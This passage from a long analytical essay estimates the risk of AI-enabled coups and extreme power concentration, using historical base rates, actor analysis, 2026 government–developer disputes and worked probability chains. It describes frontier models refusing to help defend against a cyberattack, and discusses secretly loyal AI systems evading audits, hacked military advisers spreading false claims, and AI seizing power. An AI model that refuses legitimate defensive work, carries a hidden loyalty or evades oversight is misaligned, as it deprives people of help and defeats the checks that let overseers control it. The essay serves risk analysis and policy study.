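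Dividing zero by 800 gives a risk of zero, which is too confident. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it did not:

Estimated yearly probability = (events + 1) ÷ (years observed + 2)

With no events in 800 years, the estimate is 1 ÷ 802, or about 0.12% a year. The chance of getting through twenty years without a breakdown is the yearly chance of survival multiplied by itself twenty times, so the chance of at least one breakdown is:

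1 − (801 ÷ 802)²⁰ ≈ 2.5%

The same method gives very different results for other classes and other events:

| Reference class | Event | Count | Yearly rate | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, 1950 to 2024 | Successful coup | 245 in about 12,000 country-years | 2.0% | 34% |
| Twenty rich, old democracies, 1986 to 2025 | Successful coup or breakdown | 0 in 800 country-years | 0.12% | 2.5% |
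| The same twenty | Attempted coup, if 6 January 2021 is the only one | 1 in 800 country-years | 0.25% | 5% |
| The United States in 2016, reported by Good Authority | Democratic breakdown | Treisman's model | Under 0.034% | Under 0.7% |

The 2.5% comes almost entirely from the two imaginary cases that Laplace's rule adds, one with a breakdown and one without, because the real cases include no breakdowns. A common alternative adds half a case of each kind, which halves the estimate. The data are more useful for ruling out high rates. If the true rate were 0.37% a year, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no breakdowns in 800 country-years, so anything much higher looks unlikely. That rate compounds to about 7% over twenty years.

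This bound assumes that the 800 country-years are independent, but they are not. Most of the twenty countries were allies, traded heavily with one another and lived through the same long peace among the great powers. The opposite extreme is to treat their shared experience as a single forty-year trial without a failure. The rule of succession then gives a one in three chance of failure over the next forty years, or 18% over twenty. That is surely too pessimistic, because the countries have separate courts, armies and parties, but counting 800 independent trials greatly overstates the evidence.

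The United States also belongs to V-Dem's class of declining democracies, more than half of which have already broken down. Most of the others are younger or poorer, so their breakdown rate probably overstates the risk for the United States. The rate for stable rich democracies probably understates it, since most of those 800 country-years come from places where no such decline was under way. A sensible estimate lies between the two rates, but there is no close historical precedent for making it precise, because no democracy as rich and old has declined so fast before.

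Broadening the class further, to all states, leads to gloomier conclusions. *How democracy ends a review and reevaluation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it would take extraordinary evidence to exempt today's democracies from the historical rule that all states eventually collapse. Turning that rule into a probability requires a timescale. If states lasted 300 years on average and were equally fragile throughout, the risk would be about 6% over twenty years. Many of those collapses would be conquests or civil wars, though, and a country that breaks apart has not come under the lasting control of a few people.

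### What forecasting models can predict

Statistical models can use more information than a single average. CoupCast, which researchers at the University of Central Florida run, estimates each national leader's monthly risk of being overthrown in a coup. *Predicting Regime Change* describes how the researchers combined two kinds of model and trained them on economic conditions, infant mortality, election dates, the age of the regime and each leader's background, including any military career. In 2021 the system predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali, and both countries had them.

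Two correct predictions in a region with frequent coups are modest evidence of accuracy, especially without a count of the false alarms. The training data contain only about 600 positive examples. Because coups in rich, old democracies are so rare, hardly any of those examples help identify which of these countries are at greater risk. The inputs also don't cover who controls a country's AI systems or how much of its army is automated, and the model could not have learned the effects of either from past coups. CoupCast predicts the removal of leaders, so it would not count a president slowly disabling the courts as an event.

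Even accurate forecasts may not prevent many coups. One Earth Future, the nonprofit that ran CoupCast until 2021, handed it over partly because its executive director had come to doubt that the forecasts could meaningfully affect policy.

### How coups succeed, and what AI would change

A base rate is a good guide to the future only if the conditions that produced it persist. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* gives an influential account of how military coups work. As Davidson summarised it for AXRP host Filan, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else will do. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing their own side and to end up with the winner. If they all expect the government to survive, they obey it, even if they dislike it, and it survives. If they all expect the plotters to win, they go along with the coup.

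Suppose a colonel would gain a promotion by joining a successful coup, but would lose nine times what the promotion is worth to him by joining a failed one. Joining makes sense only if he thinks the coup has more than a 90% chance of success. His fellow officers reason the same way, so a coup that everyone expects to fail gets no recruits and fails.

Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. They seize radio stations and important buildings, and announce that the senior generals support them. Davidson describes another tactic, in which they assemble the top commanders and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. When nobody objects, the claim seems true. A tenth of an army can beat the rest this way because most of the other soldiers may oppose the coup, but they can't safely find out how many of their colleagues feel the same.

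Singh's account also helps explain why established democracies have so few coups. American officers expect one another to follow the constitution, so anyone who proposes a coup expects to be alone. Decades without a coup then reinforce that expectation. But this record shows only that the expectation has held so far, and gives little indication of how large a shock it would take to break it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that robots that obey only the head of state could replace soldiers. If that happened, there would be no officers to persuade, and a coup would no longer be a coordination game among them. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with only 10% of the military systems if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. That resembles an ordinary coup by a minority, except that the majority would stay inactive because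 of its programming rather than out of fear.

Automation would also weaken resistance after a coup. Davidson cites a case in Ghana where a military government became so unpopular across society that it eventually gave power back. A regime that had automated its civil service and workforce would have less reason to do the same, so a successful coup would probably last longer. This affects the risk of extreme power concentration more than it affects the coup rate.

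Davidson and colleagues are describing AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and machines that can fully replace soldiers. Until armed forces and governments deploy such systems widely, plotters will still need human support, so the historical rate should remain a fair guide to military coups. It is a weaker guide to power grabs by incumbents, who can use less capable AI for surveillance and propaganda without replacing their staff.

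One reason to expect the rate to stay low is that many earlier technologies did not raise it. Coups became rarer after 1950 even as television, computers, satellites and the internet spread. Radio was one of the most useful tools for coup plotters, yet it did not bring military rule to long-established democracies. Institutions may also adapt to AI before it becomes dangerous. Legislatures can decide whose orders military systems follow, and governments can buy those systems from several suppliers so that no single person controls enough of them to seize power. Davidson and colleagues believe measures like these could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early.

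Automation could even make a coup harder. Human soldiers have to guess whether their colleagues would refuse an illegal order. If every military system reliably refused such orders, and everyone could verify this, a plotter would know in advance that a coup would fail. By Singh's logic, the government would then be better protected than it is now. But this depends on the systems behaving as promised, which they wouldn't if they were secretly loyal to a plotter.

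Earlier technologies are an imperfect comparison for AI because they all left rulers dependent on large numbers of people. A general with a radio station still needed soldiers who believed the broadcast. Coups and democratic breakdown may be rare in rich democracies mainly because officers and officials are willing to refuse orders, in which case automation would remove that protection. They may instead be rare because courts, parliaments and parties are strong enough to control how the state uses any new weapon, in which case much of the protection would survive. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because established democracies have always had both safeguards.

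A forecaster can still combine the record with a guess about AI. Suppose the yearly risk in a rich, old democracy stays at 0.12% for ten years, then triples for another ten as the state automates. The twenty-year risk would be about 5%, compared with 2.5% if nothing changed. A tenfold increase in the second decade would raise it to 13%. Reaching Davidson's 10% for the United States over the same period would take roughly a sevenfold increase. Forecasters can roughly estimate the starting rate from past coups, but they have to base the multiplier on judgements about how fast states will automate and who will control the systems they use.

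## Who is most likely to concentrate power with AI

How dangerous a particular person is depends on their access to the best AI, on whether they hold a position from which they could extend their control, and on whether they are willing to try. Someone who lacks any one of these poses little risk, so it makes sense to multiply them:

Risk from an actor = chance of privileged access × chance that their position lets them turn access into control × chance that they try

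Suppose a president has a 30% chance of getting privileged access, an 80% chance of being able to turn it into control, and a 20% chance of trying. Multiplying these gives a 4.8% chance that the president takes control. For a company head with chances of 90%, 25% and 20%, the result is 4.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people with opposite strengths can be about equally dangerous.

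The factors also affect one another. Davidson and colleagues expect that many people would seize power only if it happened to be within reach, so willingness probably rises with access and position. A company head can gain position by supplying the army with AI, and a president can gain access by pressuring companies. The scores below are rough judgements about the situation today.

| Actor | Access to the best AI | Position | Willingness |
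|---|---|---|---|
| Elected head of government | Medium, through companies | High | Varies with the office holder |
| Ruler of an autocracy | Medium in China, low in most others | Very high | High |
| Head of a leading AI company | Very high | Low, but could grow | Uncertain |
| Military or security official | Medium, depending on clearances | Medium | Low in old democracies |
| Hacker or foreign state | Low | Low | High for some |

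Davidson and colleagues think the biggest risks are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, but do not rank the three. They discuss foreign adversaries and senior employees mainly as people who might insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, and think a company executive is more likely to do that. Kastner's essay for the AI Futures Project focuses on the CEO. Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, is less sure that someone in one of these existing roles would seize power. She told 80,000 Hours that a seizure of power might come at the end of a long, messy process, and that some new organisation of humans and AI systems might carry it out.

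### The case for the head of state

A head of state already commands the army and the civil service, and needs AI mainly to stop soldiers and officials from refusing orders. Davidson told Filan that military AI which openly obeys the president could be enough by itself to seize power. The president would not need superhuman strategic advice, because the plan is obvious. Tension with China could justify deploying the systems quickly, and the president could argue that military drones have never checked whether an order is legal.

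All of this can happen in the open, so the plan does not depend on secrecy. Much of it might also be legal. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military, but he is not confident that its text rules out a robot army that obeys only the commander-in-chief.

Hadshar points out that this route does not require any company to be far ahead. The plan would still work with several equally good developers selling to the government, if democratic institutions had weakened and the developers failed to agree to refuse. But acting openly makes the plan harder for the president, because judges, legislators and officers can see what is happening, and a president with a fixed term may have to leave office before the army has automated enough to make those people irrelevant.

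### The case for the company head

The head of an AI company has exclusive access to its best models by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get it. Davidson and colleagues note that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and this delay would matter far more once AI was speeding up AI research. A CEO could also demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, and fewer employees would be there to notice once AI systems had taken over the research.

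The CEO has no army, but secretly loyal AI systems might spread from the company into the military, or the company might dominate industry so thoroughly that it could quickly build its own weapons. There is little precedent for either. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup, and the closest cases he mentions involve rich American companies in very poor countries, such as the fruit company behind a coup in a "banana republic". He thinks arms makers have not staged coups partly because their weapons need soldiers and partly because governments buy from several firms. Those obstacles would disappear if weapons became autonomous and a single AI developer became dominant.

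Keeping the plan secret may be the bigger problem. A test invented five years later could expose a loyalty hidden in an old model if anyone had kept a copy, and the training records could expose it too. A CEO also cannot know what employees and customers will test for. Davidson suspects that for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, if a CEO asked the company's own AI about such a plan, it would tell him he might get caught.

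Davidson's example of a company head willing to use AI to gain influence is Elon Musk. Davidson says Musk altered the prompts of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to promote political views Musk likes. Even if that is right, a visible political slant is very different from a secret loyalty. Kastner's fictional CEO has a more defensive motive. He expects the government to nationalise his company or regulate it out of existence, and he acts before it can push him aside.

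Davidson sees considerations on both sides and does not say whether a CEO or a head of state is more likely to concentrate power. Much seems to depend on how far one developer gets ahead. If several developers stay close together, the head of state looks like the greater danger, because he can still demand obedient systems from all of them, while a CEO faces rivals who can inspect his systems and offer the army alternatives. A long lead for one company would make its CEO more dangerous, especially if officials could no longer check the company's work without using its own AI.

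### Officers, insiders and outsiders

Military officials have access to weapons and classified systems, but successful coups by soldiers have been extremely rare in rich, old democracies. Davidson and colleagues describe how AI might help a few officers stage a coup even if it doesn't replace human soldiers. In their scenario, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. The few officers cleared to use the best hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. Such officers depend on clearances that their superiors can withdraw, which makes them easier to stop than a president or a CEO.

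Within an AI company, the staff who run the last stage of training may be well placed to add a hidden loyalty to a model. Davidson thinks their ideal partners would be the team that tests for hidden loyalties, although reading that team's code might be enough. Companies can make this harder by keeping the two teams' work separate. An employee would also have much less say than the CEO over whether the military uses the model.

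Outsiders have the least access. A hacker would need to be far better at cyberattack than the defenders, and armies would already have to depend on autonomous weapons. An attack could succeed if one project's AI had designed most of those weapons in a hurry and reused the same software, because a few flaws would then make much of the arsenal vulnerable. But anyone with such a large advantage would probably already be a leading AI company or government.

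### Countries that start out autocratic

Less has to change in an established autocracy, where the ruler has already subdued the courts and the legislature. Obedient AI would only have to replace the officers, officials and workers he still depends on.

Access to frontier AI is the main obstacle for most of these rulers. China may develop it domestically, but the others would have to buy it. Davidson considered whether companies could refuse to sell to such countries, or sell only systems that won't help centralise power. He thinks this would only delay the problem, because China will eventually build powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that want it.

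A dictatorship that AI makes permanent in a small country would be terrible for its people, but it might have little effect on who controls the world. Davidson adds that such a regime could still secure its future by making a deal with a stronger country. Autocracies therefore seem the most likely places for one person's rule to become entrenched, while the United States and China matter most for whether a few people could come to rule everyone.

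### Coalitions of state and company

A company and a government working together could have both access and position from the start. Hadshar can imagine power passing to a group of executives, a group of officials, or a mix of both, such as the central committee of an international AI project. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the government partly nationalises AI development and the CEO becomes one of several members of an oversight committee. Kastner calls that concentration of power "less-than-desirable", although no single person has seized control.

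Partners can also check one another, at least until whoever controls the AI no longer needs the others. In Kastner's story, the government sets up a similar committee and removes the CEO's special access, but the AI systems are already secretly loyal to him, so the committee has formal authority but no real control.

Merging the two sides can also create a new candidate. Davidson and colleagues describe a fictional government project whose leader replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He then makes the military's systems secretly loyal to him and eventually removes the president who appointed him.

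### Governments and developers in 2026

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the clearest recent evidence on who can dictate terms. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) traces the dispute to a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using technology it acquires for any lawful purpose and would not let a private vendor restrict that use. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

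Two courts have since ruled on separate legal grounds. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she observed that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology days before the designation. She thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary.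 The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic is considering further review.

Davidson and colleagues had hoped that terms of service could restrain officials, because a government cannot change them on its own. Davidson also told Filan in 2025 that companies might be in a weak position if the executive demanded AI without guardrails. The dispute partly supports both views. Anthropic kept its terms and won one of its cases, but the government could stop buying from it and make the refusal expensive. One developer's refusal also does little to limit a government that can get a similar model elsewhere. The dispute was about contract terms and is not evidence that either side wanted to seize power.

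Still, each side's stated concern resembles a mild form of one of the two main routes. Anthropic objected to uses that would expand a government's surveillance and give it weapons that need no soldiers, while the Pentagon objected to depending on systems whose behaviour a private company had shaped for its own reasons.

Relations were more cooperative on September 29, when executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* describes a voluntary pledge, apparently without legal force, that calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that independent auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That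 test is useful for detecting misaligned AI, but it could miss a secret loyalty, because a system that secretly serves the CEO may be doing what its designer intended. To detect a secret loyalty, auditors would have to compare the system with a public standard.

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that will coordinate federal work on AI and report to the president and his chief of staff. El Cronista lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a defence undersecretary and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary. The announcement did not specify the group's authority, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. The appointment shows that the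 White House wants to manage relations with developers centrally, but not that the president has gained control over any company's models or that anyone outside the executive branch will oversee how the government uses them.

### How reducing one risk can raise another

Measures against one actor may strengthen another. Hadshar gives the example of audits that search AI models for secret loyalties. These audits make a coup by a company harder, but they would also catch a loyalty that a well-meaning company had inserted so it could switch off its systems if the government used them to seize power. Government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback, because officials who can stop a reckless CEO may also be able to abuse their access.

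A policy reduces the risk of power concentration only if it lowers the total across all actors. Suppose company heads and heads of state each pose a 6% risk, and the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the total is 12%. If an audit regime halves the company risk to 3% but raises the government risk to 7%, the total falls to 10%. If it raises the government risk to 10%, the total rises to 13%. Nobody has measured these effects, and an advocate who looks only at company heads will overstate the benefit of audits if they also raise the government risk.

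People also disagree about which actor they would rather see gain power. Hadshar says that some people, if forced to choose between Google and the US government as world dictator, would pick Google because it is more competent, while others would pick the government because it is more representative and faces stronger checks. She does not think there is a robust answer.

Combining all frontier development in one government project is the hardest case, because it would end competition between private companies but give a few officials exclusive access to frontier AI. Davidson and colleagues advise against it unless other risks make it necessary. Davidson told Filan that a very carefully designed project could still be safer than the current arrangement, in which little constrains either companies or the executive. He would prefer several regulated projects. Two developers could check each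 other's models for secret loyalties, and the army could let one company's AI control a robot while another company's AI could shut the robot down.

Other measures limit both actors. Legislatures and courts could have access to AI as good as the executive's, so that oversight of companies did not depend on the president alone. Armed forces could divide control of their systems among many commanders. Hadshar also favours training government AI to follow the law, which would stop it from helping a president or a CEO break the law. Such training would do less to restrain a president who already had legal authority to command the AI.

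## The assumptions that push estimates up or down

Past coups give forecasters a starting rate, but how much AI multiplies that rate depends on several open questions about technology and institutions. A question whose answer would change an estimate substantially is called a crux. Six of them seem to explain much of the disagreement about extreme power concentration:

| Crux | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
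| Can AI replace most workers, including soldiers and officials? | The estimate rises a lot, because rulers stop needing people who could refuse | It stays closer to the historical rate |
| Will automated AI research give one developer a large, lasting lead? | It rises, mainly for company heads | A company takeover looks unlikely, but heads of state remain a danger |
| Will several developers stay near the frontier, with open models close behind? | It falls, because rivals can compete and inspect one another's systems | It rises |
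| Will AI reliably do what its operators want? | It rises, because a plotter can trust the AI | It falls for lasting human rule, though not for AI takeover |
| Will armies automate before they have safeguards? | It rises, mainly for heads of state | It falls, because legislatures have time to set rules |
| Can outsiders see what developers and governments do with AI? | It falls | It rises, especially for plans that depend on secrecy |

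### Replacing workers, officials and soldiers

Forecasts of full automation vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all human tasks by 2047. When the question was about automating all occupations, the date was 2116. These are nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording more than the researchers' knowledge of AI. The survey also predates the coding agents of 2026.

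*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. These results are a reason to lower estimates of the risk for the next few years, but they are weak evidence about the 2040s.

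Machines would also have to do physical work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. They add that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

A would-be ruler may need to automate nearly all the work of running a country. If AI did 95% of it, the people doing the other 5% might include prison guards and power station engineers, who could still bring down the regime by refusing to cooperate. AI could be doing most of the work long before it has replaced every essential group of workers.

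For armies, the key measure is the share of a country's forces that could act without any human agreeing. Counting drones would overstate this share, because a remotely piloted drone still has a pilot who can refuse. Speed also matters, because a country that automates its army over thirty years has time to find and fix bad command rules, but may not if it does so in three years during a confrontation with a rival. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious but think competition could easily overcome that caution.

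### How close the competitors are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Open-weight models are those that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. In the first five months of 2026, the best of them were on average four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed models. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

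Open models lag further behind closed ones on some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open model matches the level that closed models had reached on cyber tasks six to seven months earlier. The cyber lag matters because hacking into military systems is one possible route to a coup. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

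More recent estimates disagree about whether the gap is growing. On December 3, 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese developers could slip to nine months behind. The United States has tightened the rules on renting chips to them, and American companies have made it harder to use their models' outputs to train rival models.

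The gap between countries is larger than the gap between open and closed models. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. American companies still overtake one another. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, while Tom's Hardware reports a ranking with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first.

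These figures point towards a lower estimate for company heads, since none of them suggests that one company is widening its lead. But they compare only released models. If a company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, its rivals are three months further behind than the published lag suggests.

### Whether automated research creates a lasting lead

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any increase in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

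Return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

In one estimate of whether AI progress would sustain itself, better algorithms are measured by how much less computing power they need to reach a given level of performance. The return to research is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Capability is assumed to rise by 6.5 points on the ECI scale for each e-fold increase in efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. There is almost no evidence on how much each extra ECI point raises the productivity of AI research, so the estimate gives the minimum needed for progress to sustain itself, which is about 15% per point (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

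They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

The true figure could be even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would mean about 4% per point.

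But they believe the return is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% return would exceed it.

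If choosing different inputs from the published range can reverse a conclusion, that conclusion is weak evidence either way. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration in AI progress may stall after it begins. Suppose an AI developer's costs come equally from two steps. If AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, and progress then slows until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some better algorithms also help only when developers have more chips, and others may depend on scarce data. In a 2025 study they cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and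 superforecasters gave 8%.

The companies' own measures support higher estimates. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the release of its coding tool. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. When the company compared research decisions made by AI and people, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

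Most of these figures measure activity rather than discoveries. An engineer who merges eight times as much code is probably not making eight times as many advances, and researchers may spend more on agents because agents have become good at routine work. Both companies were also measuring themselves. The figures are good evidence that automation is spreading quickly, but they don't show how much faster research is going.

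Acceleration would give one developer a lasting lead only if its rivals did not accelerate too. If each point of model capability raises researcher output by 9%, compounding, a developer with a model 8 points better than its rival's would get about twice as much out of each researcher. The rival could close much of this gap by paying to use the leader's public model, unless the leader kept its best model for itself.

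### Obedience and visibility

Whether AI will be aligned with its operators is the hardest assumption to measure. A plotter who knows that his AI is unreliable has a reason to hold back, and wary governments will deploy less of it. If the misalignment is hidden, it offers less protection, because the plotter would go ahead anyway. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup might succeed until the AI seized power for itself.

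It also matters whom the AI obeys. In one scenario, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody designed them for a coup.

Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend on running AI for research, and they consider estimates of training compute since 2024 uncertain. METR says the companies released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could release much more. The data can also arrive late. Willison's best guess is that spending jumped in late July because OpenAI's staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, outsiders learned of the change from the chart more than a month after it happened.

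Governments may be harder to watch than companies, since much military work is secret. 80,000 Hours notes that even well-meaning officials and executives may struggle to disclose what their AI can do without leaking sensitive information. Companies seem to have become easier to watch, but visibility is still poor enough to push the estimate up.

### A worked chain

One way to combine the cruxes is to estimate the probability of each step towards extreme power concentration, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities together. The invented numbers below cover the period to 2050 and compare an optimist, who thinks lasting rule by a few people is very unlikely, with a pessimist, who thinks it is a serious possibility.

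| Link | Optimist | Pessimist | Optimist's result with the pessimist's figure for this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace most workers, soldiers and officials | 40% | 80% | 0.16% |
| One group controls AI far ahead of everyone else's | 10% | 50% | 0.40% |
| The AI reliably obeys that group | 80% | 60% | 0.06% |
| The group tries to seize a major state, and checks fail | 10% | 40% | 0.32% |
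| Its control spreads to the rest of the world and lasts | 25% | 50% | 0.16% |
| **Result** | **0.08%** | **4.8%** | |

The two results differ by a factor of 60, although the two people never differ by more than a factor of five on any single question. Raising the optimist's answer on whether one group gets far ahead from 10% to 50% has the largest effect, multiplying the result by five. Raising the answer on replacing workers from 40% to 80% only doubles it. Both changes are 40 percentage points, but the result is a product of the answers, so it grows by the same ratio as the answer that changed.

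The pessimist's figure for the link about obedience is lower than the optimist's, because the pessimist is also more worried about misalignment. Military automation and outside visibility mostly affect the link about checks, where the pessimist's figure is four times the optimist's.

Whether to include the last link depends on which event is being estimated. Without it, the pessimist's figure is 9.6%, but that is only the probability of seizing one major state.

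### What the chain leaves out

The chain describes only one route, in which one group has far better AI than everyone else. A head of state could instead buy obedient systems from several equally good developers. If AI can replace most workers and obeys its operators, the optimist might give a head of state a 2% chance of seizing control this way, and the pessimist 15%. If the two routes are otherwise independent and the last link stays the same, the optimist's total triples to 0.24% and the pessimist's rises to 8%. Omitting a route therefore distorts low estimates the most proportionally, and including this one cuts the gap between the two estimates from a factor of 60 to about 33.

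Power could also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. 80,000 Hours argues that power grabs, extreme wealth and public confusion can reinforce one another. For example, a company that pays most of a country's taxes can buy political influence, and voters who rely on its AI for advice may not notice. Adding up the probabilities of separate routes would miss cases in which several processes concentrate power only in combination.

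The links are also correlated. Suppose three things must all happen, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But suppose each 50% reflects uncertainty about whether AI progress will be fast or slow. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each thing has a 90% chance under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress, the chance of all three is (0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2, or 36.5%, almost three times as high.

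AI good enough to give one developer a huge lead would probably also be good enough to replace officials and deceive auditors, so treating these steps as independent would probably make an estimate too low. The correct method is to estimate how likely checks are to fail given such a lead, but people find it hard to treat each earlier step as settled and tend to fall back on their ordinary view of the world. Some correlations lower the estimate instead. For example, a very large lead might alarm a government into intervening before the developer could use it.

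The number of links in the chain also affects the estimate. Someone who gives a claim 80%, then divides it into four parts and gives each part 80%, ends up with 41%. A chain is useful for finding where two people disagree, but its final probability deserves little trust unless someone who estimates the outcome directly gets a similar number.

### Why power might stay distributed

A persuasive case that power will stay distributed starts from the wide availability of good AI today. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the leading open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Anyone with enough servers can offer these models, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

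Defenders may not need the best model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes a cyberattack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it defended itself with a Chinese open model. If a six-month-old model is good enough to find a hidden loyalty in an AI system or stop an intrusion, a small lead in AI will not be enough to take over a country.

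Politics could also keep power distributed. Almost everyone would lose from rule by a few people, including most of those who now control courts, armies and budgets. Ordinary people also have some leverage over AI development. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Someone who holds this view can accept that AI will transform the economy and still expect the gains to spread, as long as progress is gradual enough for legislatures and those lagging behind to keep up.

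Open models may become less available. @IT reports that developers are taking longer to publish their models' weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, and that some have tightened their licences. Meta, once a leading publisher of open models, has released a closed one. Open developers often lack a clear way to make money, and several of the strongest depend on support from the Chinese state, which could withdraw it.

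People who have access to a model may also lack the computers to run it. Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run themselves, so they depend on companies with data centres. A group that could run a million copies of a model would have a large advantage over one that could run only a thousand. And if progress speeds up, a four-month lag will mean a much larger gap in ability than it does today.

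The evidence that AI capabilities are spread across developers is a fairly strong reason to doubt a company takeover at the current pace of progress. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover by a head of state, who does not need any one developer to be far ahead.

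## Whether permanent rule by a few counts as an existential catastrophe

The expected harm of extreme power concentration depends heavily on whether it would be an existential catastrophe. That depends on how long the regime would last, how good the future would have been without it, and the moral theory used to judge it.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002. His 2013 definition covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divides such outcomes into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and later ruin. In a flawed realisation, humanity develops nearly all possible technology, but the result is dismal and cannot be fixed. A despotism that depends on advanced AI would normally be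 a flawed realisation. If the ruler froze technology to protect himself, it would be closer to permanent stagnation.

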